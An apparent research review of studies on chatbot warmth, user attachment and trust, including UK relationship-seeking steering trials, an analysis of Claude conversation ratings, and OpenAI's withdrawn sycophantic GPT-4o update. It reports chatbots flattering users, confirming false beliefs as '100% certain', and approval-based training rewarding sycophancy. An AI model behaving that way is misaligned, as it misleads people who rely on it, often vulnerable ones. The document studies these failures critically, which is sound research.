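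The warm models had error rates 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user proposed a wrong answer. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

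Retraining alone doesn't seem to explain the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could release the warmer version without noticing the drop in accuracy.

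The warmth training included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so it may have taught some sycophancy directly. That can't fully explain the rise in errors, because errors also rose on plain questions where the user had expressed no opinion. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than training it. The later title's "can reduce accuracy" fits the results better than the more sweeping title of the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

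The researchers also tested questions in which the user expressed closeness to the model. These expressions did not significantly widen the accuracy gap, so the study doesn't show that a warm model gives worse answers to users who express affection for it. But attached users often turn to a chatbot for comfort, so they may mention sadness more often, and the warm models did worst when users mentioned sadness.

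A user's judgment can therefore become less accurate even if the user's opinion stays the same. Suppose a user correctly estimates that a model is right 80% of the time. The developer then makes the model warmer, and its reliability falls by the study's average of 7.4 points, to 72.6%. If the user still says 80%, the estimate is 7.4 points too high. The same problem affects experiments that use warmth to encourage attachment, because the warmer chatbot may be less reliable.

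### Mixed evidence that warmth raises trust

Warmth can mislead people in this way only if they trust a warm model at least as much as a less warm one. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that they trust it somewhat more. The researchers varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately, with three levels of each, and 58 people tried all nine combinations. Raising warmth from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in competence increased it by 2.3.

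Competence mattered almost four times as much as warmth, which is fairly encouraging. But Kadambi and colleagues found no sign that warmth helped a competent chatbot more than an incompetent one, so a poor chatbot could gain trust just by being friendly. Warmth also raised people's ratings of the chatbot's competence by about 0.4 points. The researchers didn't score the answers for accuracy, so we don't know whether the warmer versions deserved the extra trust or the higher ratings.

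Warmth also made people feel closer to the chatbot, by about 0.8 points, but greater closeness did not always come with greater trust. Participants who discussed relationships or healthy living felt closer to it than those who discussed biology or American history, but they did not trust it more.

In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) found a small effect in the opposite direction. They used a model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot behaved like a companion, for instance by validating the user's feelings, describing emotions of its own or claiming a romantic relationship. People then read the conversations and rated the chatbot. Companion-like behaviour slightly lowered cognitive trust among 628 Americans (a coefficient of −0.13) and among 3,646 people in four countries (−0.04). It also made the chatbot slightly less likable.

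The difference may be largely due to the raters reading somebody else's conversation. An answer that opens with "Well, my darling" may comfort a person who has used the chatbot for months but embarrass a stranger. Claims of a relationship with the user were among the behaviours that most consistently lowered the ratings. CompanionSim is therefore better evidence of how outsiders see a companion than of how its users see it.

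The comparison conversations were also fairly friendly already. An automated check found validation in 57% of the conversations whose instructions hadn't asked for it. Extra companionship didn't raise the ratings. Kadambi and colleagues similarly found that nearly all the trust gained from warmth came between the lowest and middle levels. Including Naveed and Fain's, three studies have now found that making an already friendly chatbot friendlier brought little or no further trust. If that pattern holds, developers could make their chatbots somewhat less effusive without losing much of their users' trust.

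### Approval after one session is not attachment

None of these experiments shows that attachment makes people misjudge an AI. In most of them, participants rated the chatbot only minutes after first using it. Even in the three-week experiment, the researchers measured whether people felt understood, which may help a bond form but is a weaker sign of attachment than sadness at being separated from the chatbot.

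The experiments show that agreement can raise trust ratings even when users have no bond with the chatbot. Researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the differences can't come from contented users staying while disappointed ones left. Attached users who rate an agreeable companion highly may therefore be responding only to its agreement that day, as a stranger would.

To separate the effect of agreement from that of attachment, researchers could show the same replies to attached users and to newcomers, with some replies agreeing with the user and others correctly disagreeing. Agreement alone should raise both groups' ratings by about the same amount. If attachment also makes people more generous, attached users should rate even the disagreeing replies higher than newcomers do. They might instead rate those replies lower, because they came for support. Attachment would then make their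 ratings less accurate, since the disagreeing replies were correct.

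## A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot: the UK randomised trials

Most of those experiments were too short for anyone to start missing the chatbot. In spring 2025, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, paid about 2,000 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They also tracked how attached people became and how helpful they found the chatbot, so the results show whether attachment and perceived helpfulness rose together.

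### Setting the dose

A relationship-seeking chatbot, as the team defines it, shows personality, humour and simulated emotion, claims experiences of its own, confides in the user and signals that it cares about the relationship. Researchers could request this behaviour in a system prompt, but users can get a prompted model to drop it. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, the prompted models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about four points on a ten-point scale.

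The researchers therefore changed the model's internal processing. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model runs. Kirk and colleagues used layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. If h is the activation at that layer and v is the steering vector, the model carries on from

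h + λv

where λ (lambda) is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive dose makes it seek a relationship, and a negative one makes it cold and formal. Requests for a different style moved the steered model's scores by less than a quarter of a point, even at doses stronger than those in the trials.

To find v, the team built about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Training compared how probable each reply was with the vector (P_v) and without it (P_0):

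margin = log [P_v(seeking) / P_0(seeking)] − log [P_v(avoiding) / P_0(avoiding)]

If the vector doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding one, the margin is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. The training procedure randomly added or subtracted the vector v, adjusting it to increase the margin when added and decrease it when subtracted. The same vector could therefore push the model toward either kind of reply.

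In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations with the chatbot at different doses (λ). They saw it as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. The researchers chose five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same behaviour. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants already leaned towards seeking a relationship.

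The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the trials used a narrower range of λ. The trials therefore can't fully separate the effects of seeking a relationship from those of agreeing with the user. Within the trial range, results on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's. But Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on standard tests despite their extra errors, so the friendlier versions in these trials may have been less reliable in actual conversations.

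### Four weeks or a single session

The long trial enrolled 2,028 adults, matched to the UK census on age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. The researchers assigned about 400 people to each dose. Half the participants were assigned to talk about their emotions and personal lives, and the other half to debate UK policy. Separately, half got a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and half got one with no memory of them.

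Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Participants then rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100, and on Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. About 91% of those who started reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups. Dropout by disappointed users, a rival explanation for a link between attachment and trust, can therefore explain little of the results that follow.

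Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, then answered a follow-up survey a month later, with no further conversations in between. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the long trial or the single session, so differences between the two trials are weaker evidence than differences between doses.

The main comparison is the average at the two positive doses minus the average at the two negative ones. All results below are on scales from 0 to 100.

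| What participants reported in the long trial | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding (points) |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| AI is engaging | +7.40 |
| AI is likeable | +5.44 |
| AI is helpful | +0.22 |
| AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
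| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.01 |
| AI assistants really are conscious | +4.93 |

### Attachment peaked at a moderate dose

The team's main measure of attachment was separation distress, meaning agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." This and the three other signs of attachment were higher with the relationship-seeking versions. The reliance score combines people's wish to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and their own reports of having used its information or advice, so it is not a record of behaviour.

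Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of λ = 0.5, where people also found the chatbot most engaging and most like a friend. At the higher dose of λ = 1, they liked it less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people can feel at a nearly human robot, and suggest that heavy displays of emotion or claims of lived experience put users off. Of the five doses, 0.5 was also the closest to the median 2025 model.

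Separation distress grew by about 1.9 points a week on average across all versions, and faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid activity that 93% of them said they enjoyed. Losing the paid activity may explain some of the distress, but it can't easily explain the difference between doses, because every group had the same pay and end date.

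The British participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and the decline was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. A growing sense of being understood therefore cannot have made them sadder to leave. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, feeling understood rose slightly, but the two studies used different chatbots and questions, so neither result refutes the other.

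### The goodbye test

Self-reports of attachment can be unreliable, so the researchers also measured behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye did so on their own time.

In the long trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. Their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left immediately, so the questionnaire scores were related to how people behaved.

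Some of these goodbyes were probably just good manners or curiosity. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after a single session. If 44% said goodbye after a month, this ratio implies that about 28% did so after just one half-hour session. The dose had no detectable effect on goodbyes after a single session, but it did after a month, when people were again most likely to say goodbye at a moderate dose.

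But many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the simple comparison between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions showed no significant difference. The behavioural evidence for an effect of dose therefore depends on the shape of the curve. Saying goodbye to the coldest version could also be unpleasant, and 15.8% of people felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses. Goodbyes are most informative alongside the sadness ratings, because a goodbye alone doesn't show whether someone was attached.

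### Liking faded, and helpfulness stayed level

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than they had at first and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. A company that collected only first-day ratings would overestimate how engaging users would find a relationship-seeking chatbot a month later.

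Participants became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions and found them more likeable, but did not rate them significantly more helpful. Over the month, these versions scored 0.22 points higher for helpfulness (95% confidence interval −1.85 to 2.29), and that gap did not change significantly over time.

This differs from Ibrahim and colleagues' result, in which people rated conversations with a sycophantic chatbot as more helpful after three weeks. One possible reason is that half the British participants discussed policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for the proposal, which limited how much it could agree with them. Besides agreeing, the relationship-seeking versions also did things such as talking about themselves, which may have pleased people without helping them.

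Measured wellbeing did not improve. Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) and no significant difference to social health (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). The friendlier versions lifted people's mood immediately after a conversation, by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank over the month.

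On average, participants' helpfulness ratings matched the measured outcome. They rated the friendly versions as no more helpful than the cold ones, and four weeks with a friendly version did not improve their wellbeing. This is mildly reassuring about their judgment, but they may have taken "helpful" to mean clear, quick or informative. Someone debating bus fares had no reason to think the question was about wellbeing.

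People assigned to discuss their personal lives reported 8.61 points more reliance on the AI than those assigned to debate policy, yet rated it 4.34 points less helpful. Both gaps grew over the month. So people can rely on a chatbot more while finding it less helpful. But the reliance questions were about discussing problems and acting on advice, and people who spent a month discussing their careers or marriages have more of both to report than people who spent it discussing tax policy. The lower helpfulness ratings may also have been accurate, since a chatbot may be worse at helping with a marriage than at explaining tax policy.

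### Beliefs about friendship, memory and consciousness

Participants' beliefs about the nature of the chatbot changed much more than their ratings of its usefulness. The largest effect in the table, 14.48 points, is on whether they saw the AI as more like a tool or a friend, though on average they still placed it nearer to "tool". A rating closer to "friend" isn't necessarily a mistake, because calling something a friend partly describes how one relates to it.

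Perceptions of memory, however, could be checked, because the researchers knew which chatbots had it. When asked "Did the AI seem to remember your previous conversations?", people whose chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations gave an average score of 83.6, compared with 33.0 for people whose chatbot had no memory. Most people could evidently tell the difference. But among chatbots without memory, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points more personalised than the relationship-avoiding ones.

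This is the closest the trials come to showing a judgment error, because the error is in a known direction and random assignment shows that the friendlier behaviour caused it. But that behaviour may have caused the error without attachment. A chatbot that greets someone like an old friend gives her a misleading reason to think it remembers her, and a stranger reading the same greeting might make the same mistake. The question also asks how the AI "seemed", so some participants may have given a high score for an impression they knew was false.

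The change in beliefs about consciousness was smaller. People who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were 11.01 points more inclined to say that AI assistants seem conscious, and 4.93 points more inclined to say that they really are, on a combined score that also covered emotions, self-awareness, pleasure and pain. Most participants still thought AI was not truly conscious. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so we can't score these answers as right or wrong. But a change in the chatbot's style caused the shift, and style is poor evidence for or against consciousness. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so one chatbot's style also influenced beliefs about assistants that participants had not tested.

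A single session had no significant effect on belief in actual consciousness (0.88 points). Kirk and colleagues infer that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one AI to the rest. But they asked the single-session group a month after their conversation and the long-trial group at the end of their last day, so the single session may have had a small effect that wore off.

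### Two readings of the helpfulness result

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of someone in one respect raises ratings of their other qualities. For example, a teacher who likes a pupil may mark her essay too generously. If attachment to an AI produced a general halo effect, people who became sadder about leaving it should also have rated it more helpful.

The trials are evidence against a halo of that kind. Over the same month, the researchers caused differences in the same participants' attachment and liking, but their helpfulness ratings stayed level. Separation distress also grew over time, while the gap in rated helpfulness did not. Participants seem to have distinguished enjoying the AI from finding it useful, much as Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did.

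Even liking did not always increase with attachment. When Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their answers changed over the month, 45.2% came to like the AI more and became sadder to leave it. Another 23.0% became sadder to leave it while liking it less, which the team regards as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people exposed to relationship-seeking, about one more showed this second pattern, or about one more for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. These shares are rough, because the method sorts people by the direction of change and may count very small changes.

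The opposing reading relies on the difference between helpfulness and accuracy. Participants did not estimate how often the chatbot was right, and the researchers did not compare their ratings with known answers. Equal helpfulness ratings are therefore accurate only if the versions were equally helpful. Suppose the colder version gave sound advice 77% of the time and the friendlier one 70%, and users of each rated it 75. Users would then be underrating the colder version by 2 points and overrating the friendlier one by 5. Such a difference is possible, given how much the vector raised sycophancy.

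The trial also produced a fairly small difference in attachment, so its null result in the general population doesn't rule out a large distortion among the most attached users. If every extra point of separation distress added a third of a point to rated helpfulness, the 6-point difference in distress would raise helpfulness by about 2 points, which is still inside the interval. But a user whose distress was 60 points above the average would rate the AI 20 points too high. The real relationship may be far more complicated, and sadness is only one part of attachment.

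Strongly attached users appear to be few. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. The British trial recruited ordinary adults, only 4% of whom were using AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support when they joined. Its averages estimate the effect of a month of brief conversations on people like them, and are a much weaker guide to the effect on someone who has talked to a companion for hours a day over many months.

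The evidence favours a narrower distortion than a general halo effect. Friendliness made people think the AI was closer to them and credit it with a memory it lacked, but it did not make them think the AI was more useful. The mistaken belief about memory could still affect how people rely on the AI later. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a chatbot remembers her medication may not mention it when she next asks about side effects.

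To collect data on influence, the researchers also had participants talk with the AI every week about moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. These tasks could show whether people followed a relationship-seeking AI more readily, regardless of how helpful they said it was, but Kirk and colleagues kept the results for a separate paper.

### Does trust lead to dependence, or the reverse?

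The UK trials show that a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment. They provide little evidence on whether trust comes before or after attachment, because the published measures don't include trust. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that did include questions about trust. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot.

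The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever version they had. Those who trusted the chatbot more, and were more drawn to it socially, also had higher emotional dependence and more problematic use.

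Nobody assigned people to trust the chatbot, so the association between trust and dependence could mean that trust leads to dependence, that dependence leads to trust, or that loneliness produces both. Fang and colleagues list trust among individuals' characteristics, as if people had brought it with them. But trust in a particular chatbot can also grow out of using it, and people who come to depend on a chatbot have a motive to believe it deserves their trust. Even trust reported on the first day may reflect months of earlier use.

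The link with heavier use has the same problem, because people chose how long to talk, and those who were already distressed may have talked more. Controlling for loneliness at the start helps, but it doesn't account for a bad fortnight mid-trial that made someone lonelier and led them to use the chatbot more.

Encouraging people to use AI comes closer to showing the effects of use. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), a five-week exploratory study, encouraged 89 of its 149 participants to use a commercial chatbot for social and emotional conversations, while the rest carried on as usual. In the encouraged group, perceived attachment rose by 33 percentage points and perceived AI empathy by 26. These increases suggest that emotional use can make people more attached to an AI and improve their opinion of it. They are far larger than the effects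 in the UK trials, perhaps partly because people asked to seek emotional support from a chatbot can guess what the researchers expect.

Over a longer period, chatbot use and loneliness may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. If the second pattern holds, heavy users of companion chatbots were already lonelier before they started, so a survey that compares their trust with other people's will reflect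 that difference as well as any effect of their attachment.

Participants already saw the AI as a friend when researchers first asked, at the end of the first week, and this view did not change significantly afterwards. Separation distress rose mainly in the fourth week, so its rise can't have caused them to see the AI as a friend. But people who already saw it as a friend may have been sadder to lose it.

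## What Claude users' thumbs-up ratings reward

A company with millions of users will have conversation logs from some who are far more attached to an AI than most participants in the UK trials were, including people who regard it as a spouse. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for signs of attachment and for replies that could mislead people. It also checked which conversations in a second set users had rated well.

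### How a model classified the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations for them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little bearing on the study, such as routine coding help, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion potential.

Reality distortion potential is the risk that Claude's replies leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that a neighbour is spying on them. Value judgment distortion potential arises when users let Claude decide for them what is right or wrong. Action distortion potential arises when they hand over personal decisions to it, such as what to write to a partner. All three concern what could happen, because a transcript rarely shows whether the user was misled.

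The model also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: attachment, treating the AI as an authority ("authority projection"), depending on it to get through the day, and being in a vulnerable state. The attachment-scale frequencies in this table come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Attachment | What the model looks for | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user sticks to a task, or is grateful without any bond | Nearly all conversations |
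| Mild | The user enjoys the chats and may call the AI a friend, but has an independent sense of self-worth | About 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The user needs the AI emotionally, prefers it to people for support, or cares more about its approval than theirs | About 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | The user's identity or self-worth depends on the AI, as in some romantic relationships with it | About 1 in 1,200 |

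Neither confiding a trauma nor making a single remark about feeling understood counts as attachment on this scale. The model rates attachment from what the user writes about the AI, so it will miss someone who is deeply attached to Claude but talks to it only about spreadsheets. A questionnaire like the one in the UK trials might identify that person.

To test the classifications, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Attachment was among the scales with the most exact matches. But coming within one level is easy when there are only four, since a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on conversations the human had labelled "severe". The within-one-level figure also counts confusion between mild and moderate as agreement, even though Sharma and colleagues used that boundary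 to compare users' ratings.

### How often distortion appeared, and when it took hold

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for value judgment distortion appeared in about 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in about 1 in 6,000. Distortion potential was far more common in conversations on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

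Even a very accurate classifier can badly misestimate rates this low. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion it reported. Testing it on fifty conversations, chosen to include many severe cases, can't rule out an error rate that small. Sharma and colleagues offer the rates as a broad picture and warn against treating them as precise.

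Claude misled people more often by agreeing too strongly with what they already believed, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain", than by making things up, which was rare. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which users can rarely check.

The model also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, and found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. Among conversations with at least moderate distortion potential, such signs became more common as each of the four conditions became more severe, and were most strongly linked to attachment and authority projection. In one group of about 50 conversations, users adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs, and some appeared to act on them by ending relationships or sending angry messages. Most users continued to express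 belief and did not express regret.

We would expect this if attachment made people less critical of what Claude told them. But attached users may also leave more evidence of what they did next. Someone who confides in Claude every evening is more likely to come back and report that she sent the message than someone who only wanted a draft.

The attachment scale also partly measures trust. The model's instructions include an example of moderate attachment in which a user dismisses a therapist's reassurance but, when the AI offers the same reassurance, says "I actually believe it." If believing the AI helps a conversation get rated as attached, then attached conversations will contain more adopted beliefs even if attachment doesn't cause users to adopt them. The same model also rated both attachment and belief adoption from the same transcript, so an error in one rating could affect the other.

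### Approval of conversations that could mislead

Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which a user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential, for all three kinds of distortion. The researchers chart these three rates but don't give the percentages in the text. None can exceed the 79.8% baseline by more than 20.2 points.

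They found the same pattern in every subject area, so it isn't just that people discussing their relationships rate more generously than people fixing code. However, they compared conversations with distortion potential to a single baseline for the whole period, and both approval and distortion potential rose during it. In their monthly figures, 77.3% of ratings were positive up to April 2025 and 82.7% from May onwards. Suppose conversations with distortion potential were twice as common in the later period, and users rated them exactly like other conversations from the same months. Their overall approval rate would be 80.7%, or 0.9 points above the baseline, because more of them came from months when all ratings were higher. Timing could therefore explain a small gap but not a large one.

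The same trends weaken another of the study's findings. Mental health conversations made up a larger share of the total in months with more distortion potential (a correlation of 0.92), while software development conversations made up a smaller share (a correlation of −0.92). But any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated. Distortion potential was generally rising while software's share was falling, which would produce a negative correlation even if users' preferences played no part. Sharma and colleagues caution that they can't separate preference from other causes here.

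A more serious problem is how the model decided what counted as reality distortion. Its instructions treat user pushback as a reason to lower the severity rating. Suppose Claude makes the same overconfident claim to 100 people, and 60 accept it while 40 object. If 90% of the first group and 50% of the second press thumbs-up, the overall approval rate is 74%, which is below the baseline. But if the model flags only the conversations in which the user accepted the claim, the approval rate among flagged conversations is 90%. Some of the extra approval may therefore come from leaving out the people who noticed the problem.

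The ratings are also voluntary, and Anthropic warns that people tend to rate unusually good or bad conversations and that raters may not be typical users. Pressing either button also shares the conversation with the company, which could deter someone who has been exchanging affectionate messages with Claude. A fond user might press thumbs-up freely but hesitate to press thumbs-down, much as people in the 1990s were polite to the computer that had taught them. This would raise the percentage of thumbs-up ratings even if fond users were disappointed as often as anyone else.

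It is also hard to tell what a user was approving, because the buttons appear under each reply but the model classified the whole conversation up to that point. A user might press thumbs-up for a recipe an hour after Claude agreed that her sister was plotting against her.

Users also didn't see a more careful reply to compare with the one they got. Participants in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain preferred agreeable chatbots, so a more careful Claude would quite possibly have received fewer thumbs-up, but we can't tell from the logs.

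Even if these objections are right, users did not rate these conversations lower than usual. They should have done so if they had noticed the distortion and disliked it. A developer who relied on thumbs-down ratings to find misleading conversations would therefore have missed most of these.

Among users who showed signs of distortion, those who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than the baseline, while those who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave far fewer. This difference is to be expected from the signs the model used to identify each group. One sign in the second group was regret, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. One sign of a false belief was a grateful remark such as "you've opened my eyes." The difference is therefore weak evidence that people rate accurately once they learn how things turned out.

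### The missing figure for attached users

Sharma and colleagues report approval rates by type of distortion but not by users' attachment, although the model had rated attachment in the same conversations. Attachment was associated with more distortion potential, which was associated with more approval. This doesn't show that attached users approved more, because the extra thumbs-up could have come entirely from other users.

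The December sample suggests that many of them did. It contained about 13,200 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential and about 4,150 with moderate or severe attachment. Even if the second group fell entirely within the first group, it would make up less than a third of it. The rest came from people who showed mild attachment or none. Many had asked Claude to write a difficult message and received one ready to send, which is a good reason to press thumbs-up regardless of fondness.

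Attached users might give more thumbs-down than others. The logs include people who panicked when a technical glitch interrupted a relationship with Claude, or cried when it used clinical language. Such users may give a sensible reply a thumbs-down because it sounds distant. They could then approve of fewer replies than average and still favour the wrong ones. To detect this, researchers would have to compare attached and unattached users' ratings of careful replies, and separately their ratings of flattering ones, ideally in the same month and on the same subject.

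In a pilot, Anthropic (2026) let outside teams study Claude conversations through its privacy tool. Early results from the University of Oxford found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Claude's warmth may have improved users' moods, or users who were already cheerful may have drawn warmer replies. The tool relies on Claude's answers to the researchers' questions, and Anthropic reports that a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

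### What a preference model favoured

Thumbs-up ratings matter more if they influence how later models behave. Developers can use the ratings to train a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like, and then use its scores as a reward when training later models. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model of the kind used for Claude, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, also favoured replies that distort the truth.

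They began with 3,600 invented conversations, each ending with a message that invited a distorting reply. They kept the 360 that most often got a distorting reply from a model instructed to validate users and tell them what to do. For each of these, they generated 32 replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, and had Opus 4.5 judge which were distorting. They then used best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N replies the preference model scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the result.

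Suppose a fraction p of the replies to some message are distorting, and N are drawn independently. The chance that the chosen reply is distorting is then

- p^N if the preference model always avoids distorting replies, since it picks one only when there is nothing else
- p if it is indifferent
- 1 − (1 − p)^N if it always prefers them

With p = ½ and N = 4, these come to about 6%, 50% and 94%. Sharma and colleagues included the two extremes for comparison. The real preference model behaved much like the indifferent one, and the share of distorting replies changed little as N grew.

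The preference model did not strongly reward distortion, as one might have feared from the thumbs-up ratings, but it did not discourage distortion either. If a model already tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, this reward would do little to stop it. The preference model could also have favoured distorting replies to some messages and careful replies to others, which the overall result would not show.

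The test provides little evidence about attachment. Some of the invented conversations featured vulnerable users, but the researchers did not include attachment as a condition. Opus 4.5 also sometimes classified replies inconsistently for no apparent reason, and such random errors make any preference harder to detect.

Researchers can use rated conversations to test models for sycophancy even when the ratings themselves are not useful. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked what to do in their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. The researchers then had newer models continue conversations that users had shared through the feedback buttons and in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus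 4.6.

The two models differed in too many ways for Anthropic to credit any one part of the training. The test did not depend on whether the original user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because a separate model judged the new replies, so even a conversation whose user had been delighted by the flattery could be a good test case. But the judge was another version of Claude, and it may have missed some of the same things as the models it was judging.

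## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: user approval as a training signal

If a developer trains a model on thumbs-up ratings like those from Claude users, the model can pick up the ratings' faults. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic.

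OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May, it gave far more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where it said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### What OpenAI changed and why it launched

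OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

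OpenAI called this an early assessment. It gave no weights for the reward signals and no results for a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It is also unclear how new the practice was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first explanation had described teaching models with thumbs ratings as its normal practice, so perhaps only the separate reward was new.

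Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to chat with the model, and ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some staff said it felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. These impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

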